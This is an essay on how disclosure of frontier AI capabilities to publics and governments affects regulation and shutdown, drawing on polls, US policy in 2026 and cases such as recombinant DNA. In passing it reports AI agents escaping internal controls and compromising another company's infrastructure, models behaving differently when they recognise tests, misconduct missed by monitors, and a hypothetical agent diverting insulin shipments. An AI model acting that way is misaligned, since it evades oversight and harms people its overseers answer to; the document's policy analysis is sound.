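# How disclosure of AI capabilities to publics and governments affects regulation and shutdown

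## What counts as disclosure, and what can a government do with it?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. They are trained by a small number of companies, called developers, most of them in the United States and several in China. A developer usually learns what a new model can do before anyone else does, because it tests the model during training and often uses it inside the company before giving customers access. A model that is being tested or used this way but hasn't been released is called an internal model. Governments therefore have to decide whether to restrict a technology when the companies they might restrict hold most of the information about it.

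Disclosure is any transfer of information about a model's capabilities, risks or accidents from the people who hold it to the public, a government or a rival. A developer may choose to disclose, a law may require it, or an employee may leak. A government that learns something alarming may regulate the technology, do nothing, or try to get the technology for itself. Some developers worry that disclosure will lead to regulation. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, name public and regulatory scrutiny as a risk for a company that admits its models work with little human oversight.

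### How the information gets out, and to whom

The most familiar channel is the system card, a document that a developer publishes alongside a model with test results and an account of its safeguards. The developer decides most of what goes into it. Charnock and colleagues want system cards to cover internal models too, including details such as the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, provided some precedent when it published benchmark results for its Mythos model, and reported a large jump in the model's hacking ability, before releasing it. Developers also invite in outside evaluators, though they need not tell the public anything about the review. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a range of options, from continuing public reports to complete silence, even about whether a review took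 place.

Incident reports cover what goes wrong, but which events count depends on the definition used. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts alleged harms and near harms, while the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counts only events that led to harm. If an AI agent escaped its test environment and damaged nothing, the event could enter the database but would fall outside the OECD's definition. Reporting laws also differ on whether harm must have occurred. AI has no widely adopted equivalent of aviation's collection of near-miss reports.

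Pre-release review, in which a government tests a model before its release, informs officials but may not inform anyone else. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, US agencies use a classified benchmark of hacking ability to identify the models they want to review. Participating developers then give the government access for up to 30 days before the first outside partners get the model. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement for lacking any outside check. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that neither the companies nor the administration has to publish the results or say who took part.

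A demonstration to officials is more selective still, since the presenter chooses what they see. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes a more orderly way to warn governments privately. "Finders", who may be developers or independent researchers, would report a dangerous capability to a government "coordinator", which would pass the report to "defenders", the agencies able to prepare countermeasures. The public would be told later, to give defenders as much time as possible to prepare.

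Insiders also make disclosures that no company planned. In 2024 current and former employees of frontier developers signed an open letter claiming a "right to warn", which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites in its case for protecting whistleblowers. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A resignation like this reveals the risks insiders expect, but it contains no test results, and outsiders can do little to check those expectations.

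The effect of a disclosure depends on who receives it. Members of the public cannot restrict a model, but they can press those who can. Legislators can create new powers, but only slowly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts capabilities that improve month to month with major laws that typically take years. Executive agencies can act at once if an existing statute lets them. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) write in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that a government recipient needs the security to keep secrets, the competence to understand what it reads, the resources and legal authority to respond, and enough independence to respond impartially. Few bodies have all four. The US centre that tests AI models has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and by November 2026 it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing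 its research, according to the Associated Press in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

Competitors read disclosures as well. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a developer reveals it has shifted much of its computing power to internal research, rivals may feel compelled to speed up their own research. For this reason, Kolt and colleagues would send details of training runs only to governments, and share findings about risks and safeguards with developers that contribute their own. Foreign states are another audience, but even allies do not automatically receive the information the US government receives. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

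### What a government can impose

A restriction is any binding or effectively binding limit on training, using or releasing a model. Shutdown is the most severe kind of restriction, and means withdrawing a model that people already use or stopping the development of more capable ones.

| Restriction | What it means for the developer | Shutdown? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | Must tell a regulator or the public about tests, risks or incidents | No |
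| Pre-release review | Must let the government test a model before release | No |
| Licensing | Needs a permit to train or release a model | No |
| Blocked release | May not release a finished model, but may use it internally and train others | No |
| Withdrawal | Must take a model away from its users | Yes |
| Pause in training | Must stop developing more capable models for a time | Yes |
| Ban | Must stop indefinitely | Yes |

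The order only roughly tracks severity. A licence that the regulator never grants amounts to a ban, and a developer might prefer a short pause to losing its best-selling product. Pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, stops short of shutdown. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies urged the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

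A measure's legal form can differ from its practical effect. Executive Order 14409 expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements, as the law-firm blog Alston Privacy notes in *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses*. Review under the order is therefore voluntary, and it counts as a restriction only to the extent that a developer cannot refuse it in practice. A June 2026 directive barred only foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. It was in effect a withdrawal because, as the company explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it had to disable both models for every customer to comply.

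Several developers have also written the severe measures into their own rules. The *International AI Safety Report* compares these frameworks. Under Meta's, a "high" risk rating means no release and a "critical" one means stopping development. OpenAI's has a similar clause that halts work until safeguards are adequate. These commitments are voluntary, and outsiders have so far done little to assess whether companies keep them.

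### From a test result to a decision

A disclosure leads to a restriction only if six things happen. The information must exist, and somebody must release it. The audience must believe it, and it must then become politically urgent. It must reach an official with the legal power to act, and that official must decide to use that power.

Suppose an imaginary developer, Larch, has an internal model that can switch off the pumps of a city's water system. If Larch never tests the model on industrial machinery, nobody will know it can do this. If Larch does run the test, it may keep the result private on its lawyers' advice. If it publishes, engineers may dismiss the result because the simulated pumps lacked the locks that real ones have. Even if they believe it, ministers may be too busy with a bank collapse to respond. Or the story may stay in the news for a month and reach the water regulator,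 who can order utilities to change their passwords but has no authority over AI models. An official who could block the release may decide that the risk is tolerable, or that her own government could use such a model.

Kolt and colleagues observe that a legal obligation to disclose safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously, which could leave less information to disclose. They add that developers might withhold results to protect trade secrets or their reputation, to avoid legal liability, or because they fear that competitors will stay silent and look safer.

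Belief in disclosures is fragile because outsiders can seldom check them. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, cite American food labels, a favourite model for AI transparency, as a warning. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agencies responsible later gave up on random sampling. AI is also hard to test because models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently during them, as the *International AI Safety Report* points out.

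Much of the legal power US officials have was created for other purposes. In September 2026 the Singapore broadcaster CNA listed the main possibilities, including consumer-protection law against false safety claims and statutes on fraud and computer crime. Each of these requires a deception, a crime or an injury, and an alarming laboratory result may involve none of them. *Coordinated Disclosure* also found that no agency was clearly responsible for receiving disclosures about newer risks such as deception by models.

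Confidential testing can lead to government action without first creating public urgency, because it gives information directly to officials, some of whom have powers they can use immediately. But if those officials do nothing, no outsider can press them to act. Confidential testing is much less useful to a legislature, since legislators usually need some public reason to vote for a bill.

### Restriction, inaction or acquisition

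After a disclosure, a government can restrict the technology, leave it alone, or try to obtain or control it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes an extreme version of each. The "Halt" is a global moratorium on frontier AI, possibly lasting decades. "Light-Touch" is roughly the present arrangement, with private companies in charge and little government intervention. In the "US National Project", the American government races to build advanced AI and establish unilateral control over it. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards human extinction as a likely result of the current course, and they argue openly for the Halt. Their classification is useful even to readers who reject that view, as is their prediction that Light-Touch cannot last because governments will step in as AI becomes militarily and economically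 important. If they are right, proof of a powerful capability makes inaction less likely without making restriction more likely.

A government that learns a model can break into computer networks has reason both to keep it from others and to want it for itself. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), notes that Executive Order 14409 treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The order gives the government early access to the strongest models but does not require them to be licensed.

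### Why the cause is hard to establish

A disclosure caused a restriction only if the government would have acted differently without it, and nobody can observe what the government would have done. Comparing periods of high and low disclosure does not help much, because a jump in capability gives developers more to report and, at about the same time, makes accidents more frequent and more serious, raises the revenue available for lobbying, and increases the government's own interest in the technology.

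The summer and autumn of 2026 are a typical example of how hard it is to isolate the effect of one disclosure. In July OpenAI reported that its agents had escaped internal controls and compromised the infrastructure of another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic reported break-ins by its own models, employees published their statement on pacing, and senators began debating stronger controls, with congressional elections due in November. The Associated Press reports that Trump made a series of policy changes after an Anthropic engineer resigned in September with a warning. The resignation may well have caused those changes, but so much else was happening that the sequence alone cannot establish it.

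A harder problem is that people choose what to disclose with the likely response in mind. If developers published only the findings they expected governments to tolerate, governments would not respond, and an observer would conclude that disclosure has no effect, even if the unpublished findings would have led to a ban. If a developer published a frightening result because it wanted rules that would burden its rivals more than itself, and a restriction followed, the observer would credit the disclosure with what lobbying achieved. The first bias understates the effect of disclosure and the second overstates it, and there is no general way to know which is larger.

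It is also hard to estimate how much goes undisclosed. *Deviant Machines* (2026) uses a criminology term, the "dark figure", for misconduct by AI systems that is never recorded. OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the training runs behind two of its reported cases. A dataset from the research group Transluce moved the earliest known agent activity from May back to March, and possibly to November 2025. Press coverage measures harm incompletely, as *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) notes, and it also helps set the political agenda. A study that uses headlines to measure danger will therefore almost always find that danger predicts political attention, even if it doesn't.

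Some evidence avoids part of this problem. The developer does not choose when a leak happens, although the leaker does. When several governments receive the same information and respond differently, the information alone cannot explain the difference. In a survey experiment, the researcher randomly assigns what each person reads. This removes the selection problem entirely, but only for effects on belief and opinion, which are far removed from any official's decision.

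## Does learning about AI capabilities make the public favour restriction?

Most Americans already wanted tighter control of AI before the main disclosures of 2026, and the size of that majority hardly changed afterwards. The disclosures may have made some people more worried, but repeated polls give little sign that they turned opponents of regulation into supporters. Many more people want rules for AI than want a pause, and few choose a ban when a pollster offers something milder.

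### Regulation, slowing down, pausing and banning

*Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (Pulse of NH) reports views on regulation from an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults in October 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) covers views on the speed of development, from AP-NORC interviews with 2,140 adults in late September. *Poll* (The Blaze, 2026) describes a Politico survey that asked 2,064 adults about a pause, also in September. *AI Safety Majority Report* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) gives the answers of 1,007 likely voters polled in June about bans. The institute is an advocacy group that favours caution.

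| Restriction | Source | Position | Share choosing it | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More regulation | The Pulse of NH | The federal government is not doing enough to regulate AI | Two-thirds | About the right amount: 22% |
| Slower development | Labow | AI in the US is developing too quickly | 64% | About the right pace: a quarter |
| Pause | The Blaze | Pause AI development to reduce the risks | 48% | Continue: 31% |
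| Ban | AI Policy Institute | Ban more powerful AI | 21% | Mandatory standards: 66% |

The 21% for a ban comes from a forced choice between a ban and mandatory safety standards. When the AI Policy Institute offered the same voters a choice between a ban and no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. Campaigners for or against a ban could therefore truthfully cite whichever figure suits them. Standards easily beat both alternatives, winning 78% to 8% against no regulation. Most of these voters seem to want binding rules, and would accept a ban mainly if they could get no other regulation.

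Question wording affects support for a pause about as much. The Future of Life Institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025), commissioned by an advocacy group, found that just under two-thirds of 2,000 adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove safety, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. Politico found lower support for a pause, 48%, when its question included an argument for each side. The argument for a pause was that AI is already advanced enough, and the argument against was that stronger models would bring large benefits, according to the Ukrainian outlet Irtafax in *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). Politico also asked the question in Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada and France, and between 45% and 51% chose the pause in each of those countries and the United States. Public opinion therefore can't explain much of the difference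 between American and European AI policy.

Competition with China complicates public support for slowing AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September. Very few wanted to stop AI completely and the general preference was to slow down, but most also thought the US must develop AI faster than China does. In December 2025, a Fox News poll, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, had asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between these aims. Eight in ten preferred careful development, and two in ten preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. But in Politico's September survey, as Irtafax reports, nearly half of Trump's 2024 voters said the US shouldn't fall behind other countries even if keeping its lead meant taking risks. Wanting slower AI development is consistent with wanting America to lead if rivals slow down too.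 It is less clear from the polls what people would want if rivals refused.

### Opinion before and after the disclosures of 2026

The cleanest comparison is between two national surveys of about 1,300 people each, which the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania ran before and after Anthropic announced its Mythos model's hacking ability in April. The share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI was 65% in February and March and 68% in June and July. According to the center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), that difference is small enough to be chance. The share expecting AI to harm the country over the next ten years went from 42% to 39%, which is also within the margin of error.

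Opposition to building a data centre nearby rose from 49% to 61%, the largest shift on any AI question in the two surveys. This shows that the surveys could detect a large change over four months, which makes the flat result on regulation more convincing. But they can't separate the effect of Mythos from that of everything else that happened in those months. The news about Mythos could have raised support for regulation while something else lowered it by the same amount.

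The second Annenberg survey closed on 19 July, too early to capture any effect of September's resignations and warnings, so looking for one means comparing different pollsters. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share who held that view at 63% in February. YouGov (2026) found 71% in early May, after Mythos, and AP-NORC found 64% in late September. These polls give no evidence of a lasting rise, and the apparent fall over the summer could come entirely from differences in the answer options. Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16% did, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked a speed. Among people who gave Pew a definite answer, 75% said AI was advancing too quickly. Comparable long-run data on AI opinion is rare, as Our World in Data points out.

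Older polls suggest that disclosure could have raised support for restriction only a little, because support was already high. In July 2023, before any of the current models existed, YouGov polled 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports that 72% preferred to slow AI development and 8% to speed it up, and that 86% thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe. People who already believe this learn little from a test result showing that a model is dangerous.

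Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes to AI worsened in 2026 after improving for two years, most of all among young adults. But Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had already reported worsening views on 30 March, before the Mythos announcement. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that in May, after the announcement, nearly eight in ten registered voters told Fox News that federal action on AI regulation was extremely or very urgent. Urgency could plausibly rise even where support for regulation stays flat, and it may matter more to politicians, but a single poll can't show whether it rose.

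### Does information cause support?

People who think AI is riskier are more likely to support restricting it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports this finding from the 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of 1,099 US adults. It held for both "soft" regulation, such as slowing development, and "strong" regulation, such as banning advanced systems. People who trusted the government were also more likely to support both kinds, while those who trusted AI companies or the technology itself were less likely to support restrictions.

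If these relationships are causal, a disclosure could push opinion on restriction in two directions at once. Suppose a developer announces that its new model can break into banks, and explains how it is keeping the model under control. Readers may conclude that AI is more dangerous than they thought, which is associated with more support for restriction, and also that this company is unusually honest, which is associated with less.

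The link between perceived risk and support for bans may not be causal. The AIMS responses were collected at a single point in time, so they can't show whether perceived risk leads people to support bans or whether a general dislike of technology companies causes both. They are also from 2023, when the risks people had in mind were largely hypothetical.

People can learn about AI by hearing about it or by using it, which are quite different experiences. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for party, age, education and several other characteristics. When they considered use and hearing together, only use predicted a less negative outlook. The survey's detailed results show that 63% of heavy users thought the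 government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 71% of non-users. Using AI therefore seems to go with more optimism about the technology but only slightly less support for regulation. Enthusiasts also choose to use AI more, so their use may be a result of their optimism.

Political message testing suggests that support for moderate rules may not depend on fear of catastrophe. In *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), the consultancy Engagious tested six policies, including a compulsory "kill switch" for use in a crisis and stronger export controls on AI chips, and found that respondents backed them whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. This is in some tension with the AIMS result. Perhaps a kill switch sounds sensible to almost everyone, while people accept the obvious drawbacks of a ban only if they think the danger is serious. If so, frightening disclosures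 would have little effect on support for safety standards and more on support for a shutdown.

Engagious also tried to persuade people to take catastrophic risks seriously by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found the argument fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. The effect of a warning may also depend on how the audience views the people giving it.

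Randomised survey experiments give firmer evidence about cause. Heinrich and Witko (2024) tested the effect of presenting AI as a threat to jobs. According to a summary by Bullock and colleagues, this framing increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. This is evidence that information can change the policy opinions of at least some people. But job loss is easy for most people to picture, and the result doesn't show whether news of a hacking capability or an escaped agent would have the same effect.

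An experiment could give one group an account of what a model can do, a second group the same account with a paragraph about Chinese competition, and a third group something unrelated to read. All three would then choose between the same policies, including a ban, and answer again some months later. The second round matters because people who have just read an alarming article may agree to almost any safeguard, and their support would need to last the much longer time it takes to pass a law. Comparing the first two groups would show whether fear of China cancels the effect of the disclosure, which an ordinary poll cannot establish.

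### Officials as an audience

Officials' opinions appear to have shifted more than the public's in at least one case. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected local officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023, before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Agreement that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. In 2022, officials were split almost evenly on whether AI's overall effect by 2100 would be good or bad. A year later, 55% expected it to be bad and 22% expected it to be good.

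Hatz and colleagues can't rule out other influences that year, but they think it reasonable to expect further jumps in support as AI advances. Public opinion held steady in 2026, which is a reason to doubt this, although the two cases differ. Support among officials started lower, so there were more of them left to persuade. Any official could also try ChatGPT, whereas most people learned of Mythos's abilities from the news. People may be more persuaded by a capability they can see for themselves than by one a company describes.

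The respondents were county, municipal and township officials, and 57% of them thought it unlikely that they would have to make decisions about AI in the next few years. Their views are weak evidence of how a senator or a national security official would respond. Only 30% felt adequately informed to make decisions about AI, while 52% felt inadequately informed, and this finding probably applies to other politicians too. Politicians who feel inadequately informed have more to learn from a briefing than voters who settled their views in 2023.

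ControlAI, a campaign group, has been briefing UK parliamentarians about the dangers of advanced AI and seeking their support for binding rules. The group reports its own results, and a list of supporters doesn't show whether the briefings changed anyone's mind, because members of parliament who agree to a meeting about AI risk may well be sympathetic beforehand. Publicly supporting a campaign is also much easier than voting against one's own party. ControlAI could learn more by inviting members in random order and comparing those it had briefed with those still waiting. Even a large effect on their stated views wouldn't show whether they would risk political support to back a bill.

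### Why majority support need not become law

Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports that Jack Clark of Anthropic responded to the 2023 poll by remarking on a divergence between elite and popular opinion. Three years later, the public still wants more AI regulation than it has.

One reason is that few people vote on the issue, so politicians lose few votes by ignoring majority support for regulation. The US magazine The Argument polled 3,008 voters in May and June 2026. About a quarter thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, yet only 6% placed AI among their top two issues. A voter who expects extinction may reasonably choose between the parties on the cost of living if they doubt either would do anything about AI. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and Data Centers* similarly found that 60% wanted more regulation but few treated AI as a priority.

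Neither party has much to gain from taking up AI regulation, either. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither, according to Labow. The University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact* reports Pew's finding that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. People evidently want more regulation even though they expect the government to do it badly. Voters also disagree about who should be in charge, so a majority for regulation can easily split once a bill has to name the regulator. In the December Fox News poll, 28% chose the tech industry itself, 26% state governments and 24% Congress.

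Partisanship could further divide the public's response. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in 2023, liberals (42%) and conservatives (45%) were about equally likely to be concerned that AI might wipe out humanity. By 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was nearly unchanged among conservatives, at 44%. (Concern reflects both how likely people think extinction is and how bad they think it would be, so these figures aren't estimates of probability.) Both groups lived through the same disclosures, so they either heard different accounts of them or interpreted the same accounts differently.

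The parties may also have moved apart during 2026 on the speed of AI. In YouGov's poll at the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly, compared with 76% and 54% in AP-NORC's September poll. Some of the difference between the polls may come from their methods. But Republicans may also be following Trump, who opposed a slowdown, citing China. Hatz and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to adopt their party leaders' views on polarised issues. If so, further warnings could widen the gap without adding to overall support. On regulation, a majority of Republicans (54%) still told the ABC pollsters in October that the government was doing too little.

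Regulation has fewer opponents than supporters, but the opponents care more and have more money. The investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put tens of millions of dollars into the 2026 midterm elections to elect AI-friendly candidates and lobby for light rules, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026). A licensing law could cost a developer billions, so developers have good reason to contest every clause. Any one voter would gain only a somewhat lower risk of harm, which is rarely enough reason to follow a bill through committee.

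The public's various fears also call for different laws. In the October poll reported by The Pulse of NH, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of many jobs disappearing, 62% of people losing the ability to make their own decisions and 33% of human extinction. In Annenberg's survey, the worst-rated areas were privacy, children's safety online and employment. Legislators can respond to worries about children with age limits on chatbots, and to worries about work with retraining, without regulating the development of frontier models. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that roughly eight in ten adults want the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control. About as many want it to protect workers, which is a more familiar task and has better-organised supporters.

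Data centres show what can happen when the harms are local and easy to see. People who objected to them in Quinnipiac's polling mainly cited electricity prices, water and noise. In an early 2026 Politico poll, 37% supported a new data centre in their area, but only 23% did if it would add $5 to their monthly energy bill, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*. By the summer, New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centres, as the Annenberg Public Policy Center notes. The usual political imbalance is partly reversed here, because the harms are concentrated on residents near a site, who can press the officials who already control permits. Such pauses might slow AI development by limiting computing power, even though their supporters may have no opinion about dangerous capabilities. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious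 But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* argues that opposition to data centres and fear of extinction are separate forms of hostility to AI. The Annenberg figures fit this, since opposition to data centres rose while general views of AI stayed flat.

Polls taken before a crisis may still underestimate how strongly the public would react to one. Discussing its survey, The Argument's polling team recalled that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, was unpopular in advance, but polls didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it. The team's own survey may show a similar pattern, since voters opposed banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where AI is already in use. Experiencing a technology's effects may change political priorities in a way that reading about its capabilities doesn't.

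## When have revealed dangers led to restriction of other technologies?

Shocking events reliably draw attention to a technology, but they change the law much less often. Political scientists who study disasters have found that the outcome depends heavily on what was already in place, such as a drafted bill or an official with the power to act. Five cases from biology, nuclear energy, driverless cars and social media mostly fit that finding. Officials who could already withhold money or suspend a permit imposed the quickest restrictions, while the weakest response came from a legislature that had to write a new law.

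### Why attention often fails to change the law

The best-known theory of how issues reach lawmakers comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who based it on interviews with people in US health and transport policy. Kingdon described three mostly independent "streams": problems that compete for officials' attention, policies that specialists work on, and politics, which shifts with elections, lobbying and the public mood. A new law becomes likely only when a recognised problem, an available policy and favourable politics coincide, and this "window of opportunity" soon closes.

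A disaster can open the policy window. Kingdon called such disasters focusing events, and Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, later defined the term more strictly. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) lists Birkland's conditions. The event must be sudden and fairly rare, and it must cause harm or suggest that harm is possible. The harm must fall on a particular place or group, and policymakers and the public must learn of the event at almost the same time. An event that meets these conditions is still only a "potential" focusing event, because nobody can know its effect in advance.

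Many AI disclosures don't meet the condition about timing. Officials who test a model confidentially learn about it before the public does, and a company whose research leaks may have known the findings for years. AI capabilities also improve gradually, which makes them more like an epidemic than an oil spill. DeLeo and colleagues found that COVID-19 held much of Congress's attention but had not, by early 2021, produced lessons that policymakers could apply to similar threats. They also cite research suggesting that policy windows tend to open after events accumulate. If so, the run of AI incidents in 2026 could matter more than any one of them alone.

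Birkland (2019), *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, argues that disasters often multiply the explanations of what went wrong, though Birkland once thought they clarified it. After the Columbine school shooting of 1999, people blamed guns, video games, lax parenting and underfunded schools. Congress responded mainly with money for school security and harsher penalties. It had few other realistic options, because the constitution protects entertainment, the gun lobby was strong and schools are a local responsibility. Congress passed the USA Patriot Act within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, although the commission that investigated them didn't report until 2004. The act consisted largely of powers that conservatives had wanted for years.

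An event can still break a legislative deadlock. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska, and television viewers saw oil-covered birds in what they thought of as untouched wilderness. Congress had argued about oil spills for years without agreeing on a bill, but it passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990.

Downs (1972) described how public attention to a problem usually rises and falls. At first only experts worry. Then something dramatic leads to "alarmed discovery" and enthusiasm for solving the problem, until people realise what a solution would cost and gradually lose interest. The issue is then neglected for a long time, with occasional revivals. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) reports that the organisations responsible for an issue are busiest when public concern peaks or immediately afterwards. Delay therefore helps whoever opposes a restriction. Birkland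 notes that the National Rifle Association argues against acting in haste after a school shooting, and that defenders of the status quo can often just wait.

Long periods without change may also reflect what the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones called a policy monopoly. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes this as a stable arrangement that controls how people define an issue and who gets access to the institutions dealing with it. Policy can change abruptly when the monopoly breaks down, which may happen well before the event that people credit for the change. Baumgartner and Jones, as Birkland reports, found that the pro-nuclear monopoly in the United States had collapsed by 1974 and that new civilian reactors were already "for all practical purposes, dead". Many people instead believe that the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in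 1979 ended the construction of American nuclear plants.

### Warning events in the debate about AI

A warning event is an incident or demonstration, short of catastrophe, that reveals a danger and might prompt action. Some people who expect advanced AI to cause a catastrophe hope for one, since it might persuade governments to act when arguments have not.

Some advocates of halting the development of superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than any human, have listed the conditions an event would have to meet to lead to restrictions on AI. It would have to happen early enough to leave time for a response, and be vivid, sudden and surprising, because people get used to gradual change. The public would have to blame AI and want less AI development as a result, and a suitable policy would have to be available. These advocates doubt that any likely event would meet all the conditions. If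 someone used AI to start a pandemic, investigators might never establish that AI was involved, and governments would want more AI to help develop vaccines. A cyberattack on the power grid would be easier to connect to AI, but the obvious response would be to buy AI systems for defence.

Much of this list restates Kingdon and Birkland, but it usefully adds the condition that people respond by wanting less of the technology. Birkland, following Baumgartner and Jones, treats greater attention to a problem as mostly negative attention. That is reasonable for oil spills, which nobody wants, but a government that sees an AI model break into a bank may well want the model.

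Some campaigners for a pause in AI development argue that people interpret events using what they already believe, so persuasion has to come before the event. Suppose an AI agent at a logistics company starts diverting insulin shipments, and hospitals run short. Early reports might attribute the shortage to a software update, a strike or foreign hackers. By the time investigators identified the agent as the cause, most people would have settled on an explanation or stopped following the story. Only those who had already thought about AI agents pursuing the wrong goals would see the incident as evidence of a wider danger.

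This argument is plausible but hard to test, because its supporters can say there was enough groundwork whenever an event leads to restriction and too little whenever it doesn't. A proper test would have to measure people's beliefs before the event and compare places where those beliefs differed.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern objects more fundamentally in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* that people have to interpret an event as a warning, and they may not. Gwern's example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. Some people saw an early sign of dangerous AI, but many found the threats funny because Sydney obviously couldn't carry them out. Nothing terrible happens in a near miss, so anyone who wants reassurance can find it. Gwern compares this to people who hear how often the Cold War nearly turned nuclear and conclude that it was never going to.

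Three Mile Island supports Gwern's point. The accident did no visible damage and by all accounts killed nobody, and Birkland found that the nuclear industry was more willing to discuss it before Congress than the oil industry was to discuss the *Exxon Valdez*. The nuclear industry presented the accident as a success, since the plant's layers of protection had worked. But Gwern goes further and says there will be no warning shots, and the history of genetic engineering is a strong counterexample.

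### Recombinant DNA

Biologists first became alarmed about genetic engineering in 1971, when Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, told a summer course about a planned experiment. It would put genes from a monkey virus that caused tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, feared that the altered bacteria could spread cancer and telephoned Berg to object. Mertz dropped the plan, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025). In *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*, Pollack and Cobb (2022) recall that Pollack and a colleague also drafted a letter to *Science* and *Nature* about the danger but never sent it.

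In July 1974, after other researchers had shown how easily they could move genes between species, Berg and ten colleagues published a warning. They asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. These included experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or genes from tumour viruses. The following February, about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed on conditions for resuming research, though the most worrying experiments remained off limits.

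The scientists left thinking they had reassured the public. But Time's *Doomsday* reported that newspapers that had largely ignored the subject began printing frightening headlines, and that Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings two months later. Donald Fredrickson, who ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH) at the time, described years of hearings, lawsuits and draft bills in Fredrickson (1991), *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*.

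On 23 June 1976, the NIH issued safety guidelines that matched each type of experiment to a level of containment, from an ordinary laboratory to one with airlocks and protective clothing. Because the NIH paid for most of this research, it could enforce the guidelines without a new law by withdrawing funding. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, Fredrickson preferred guidelines partly because the NIH could revise them more easily than regulations.

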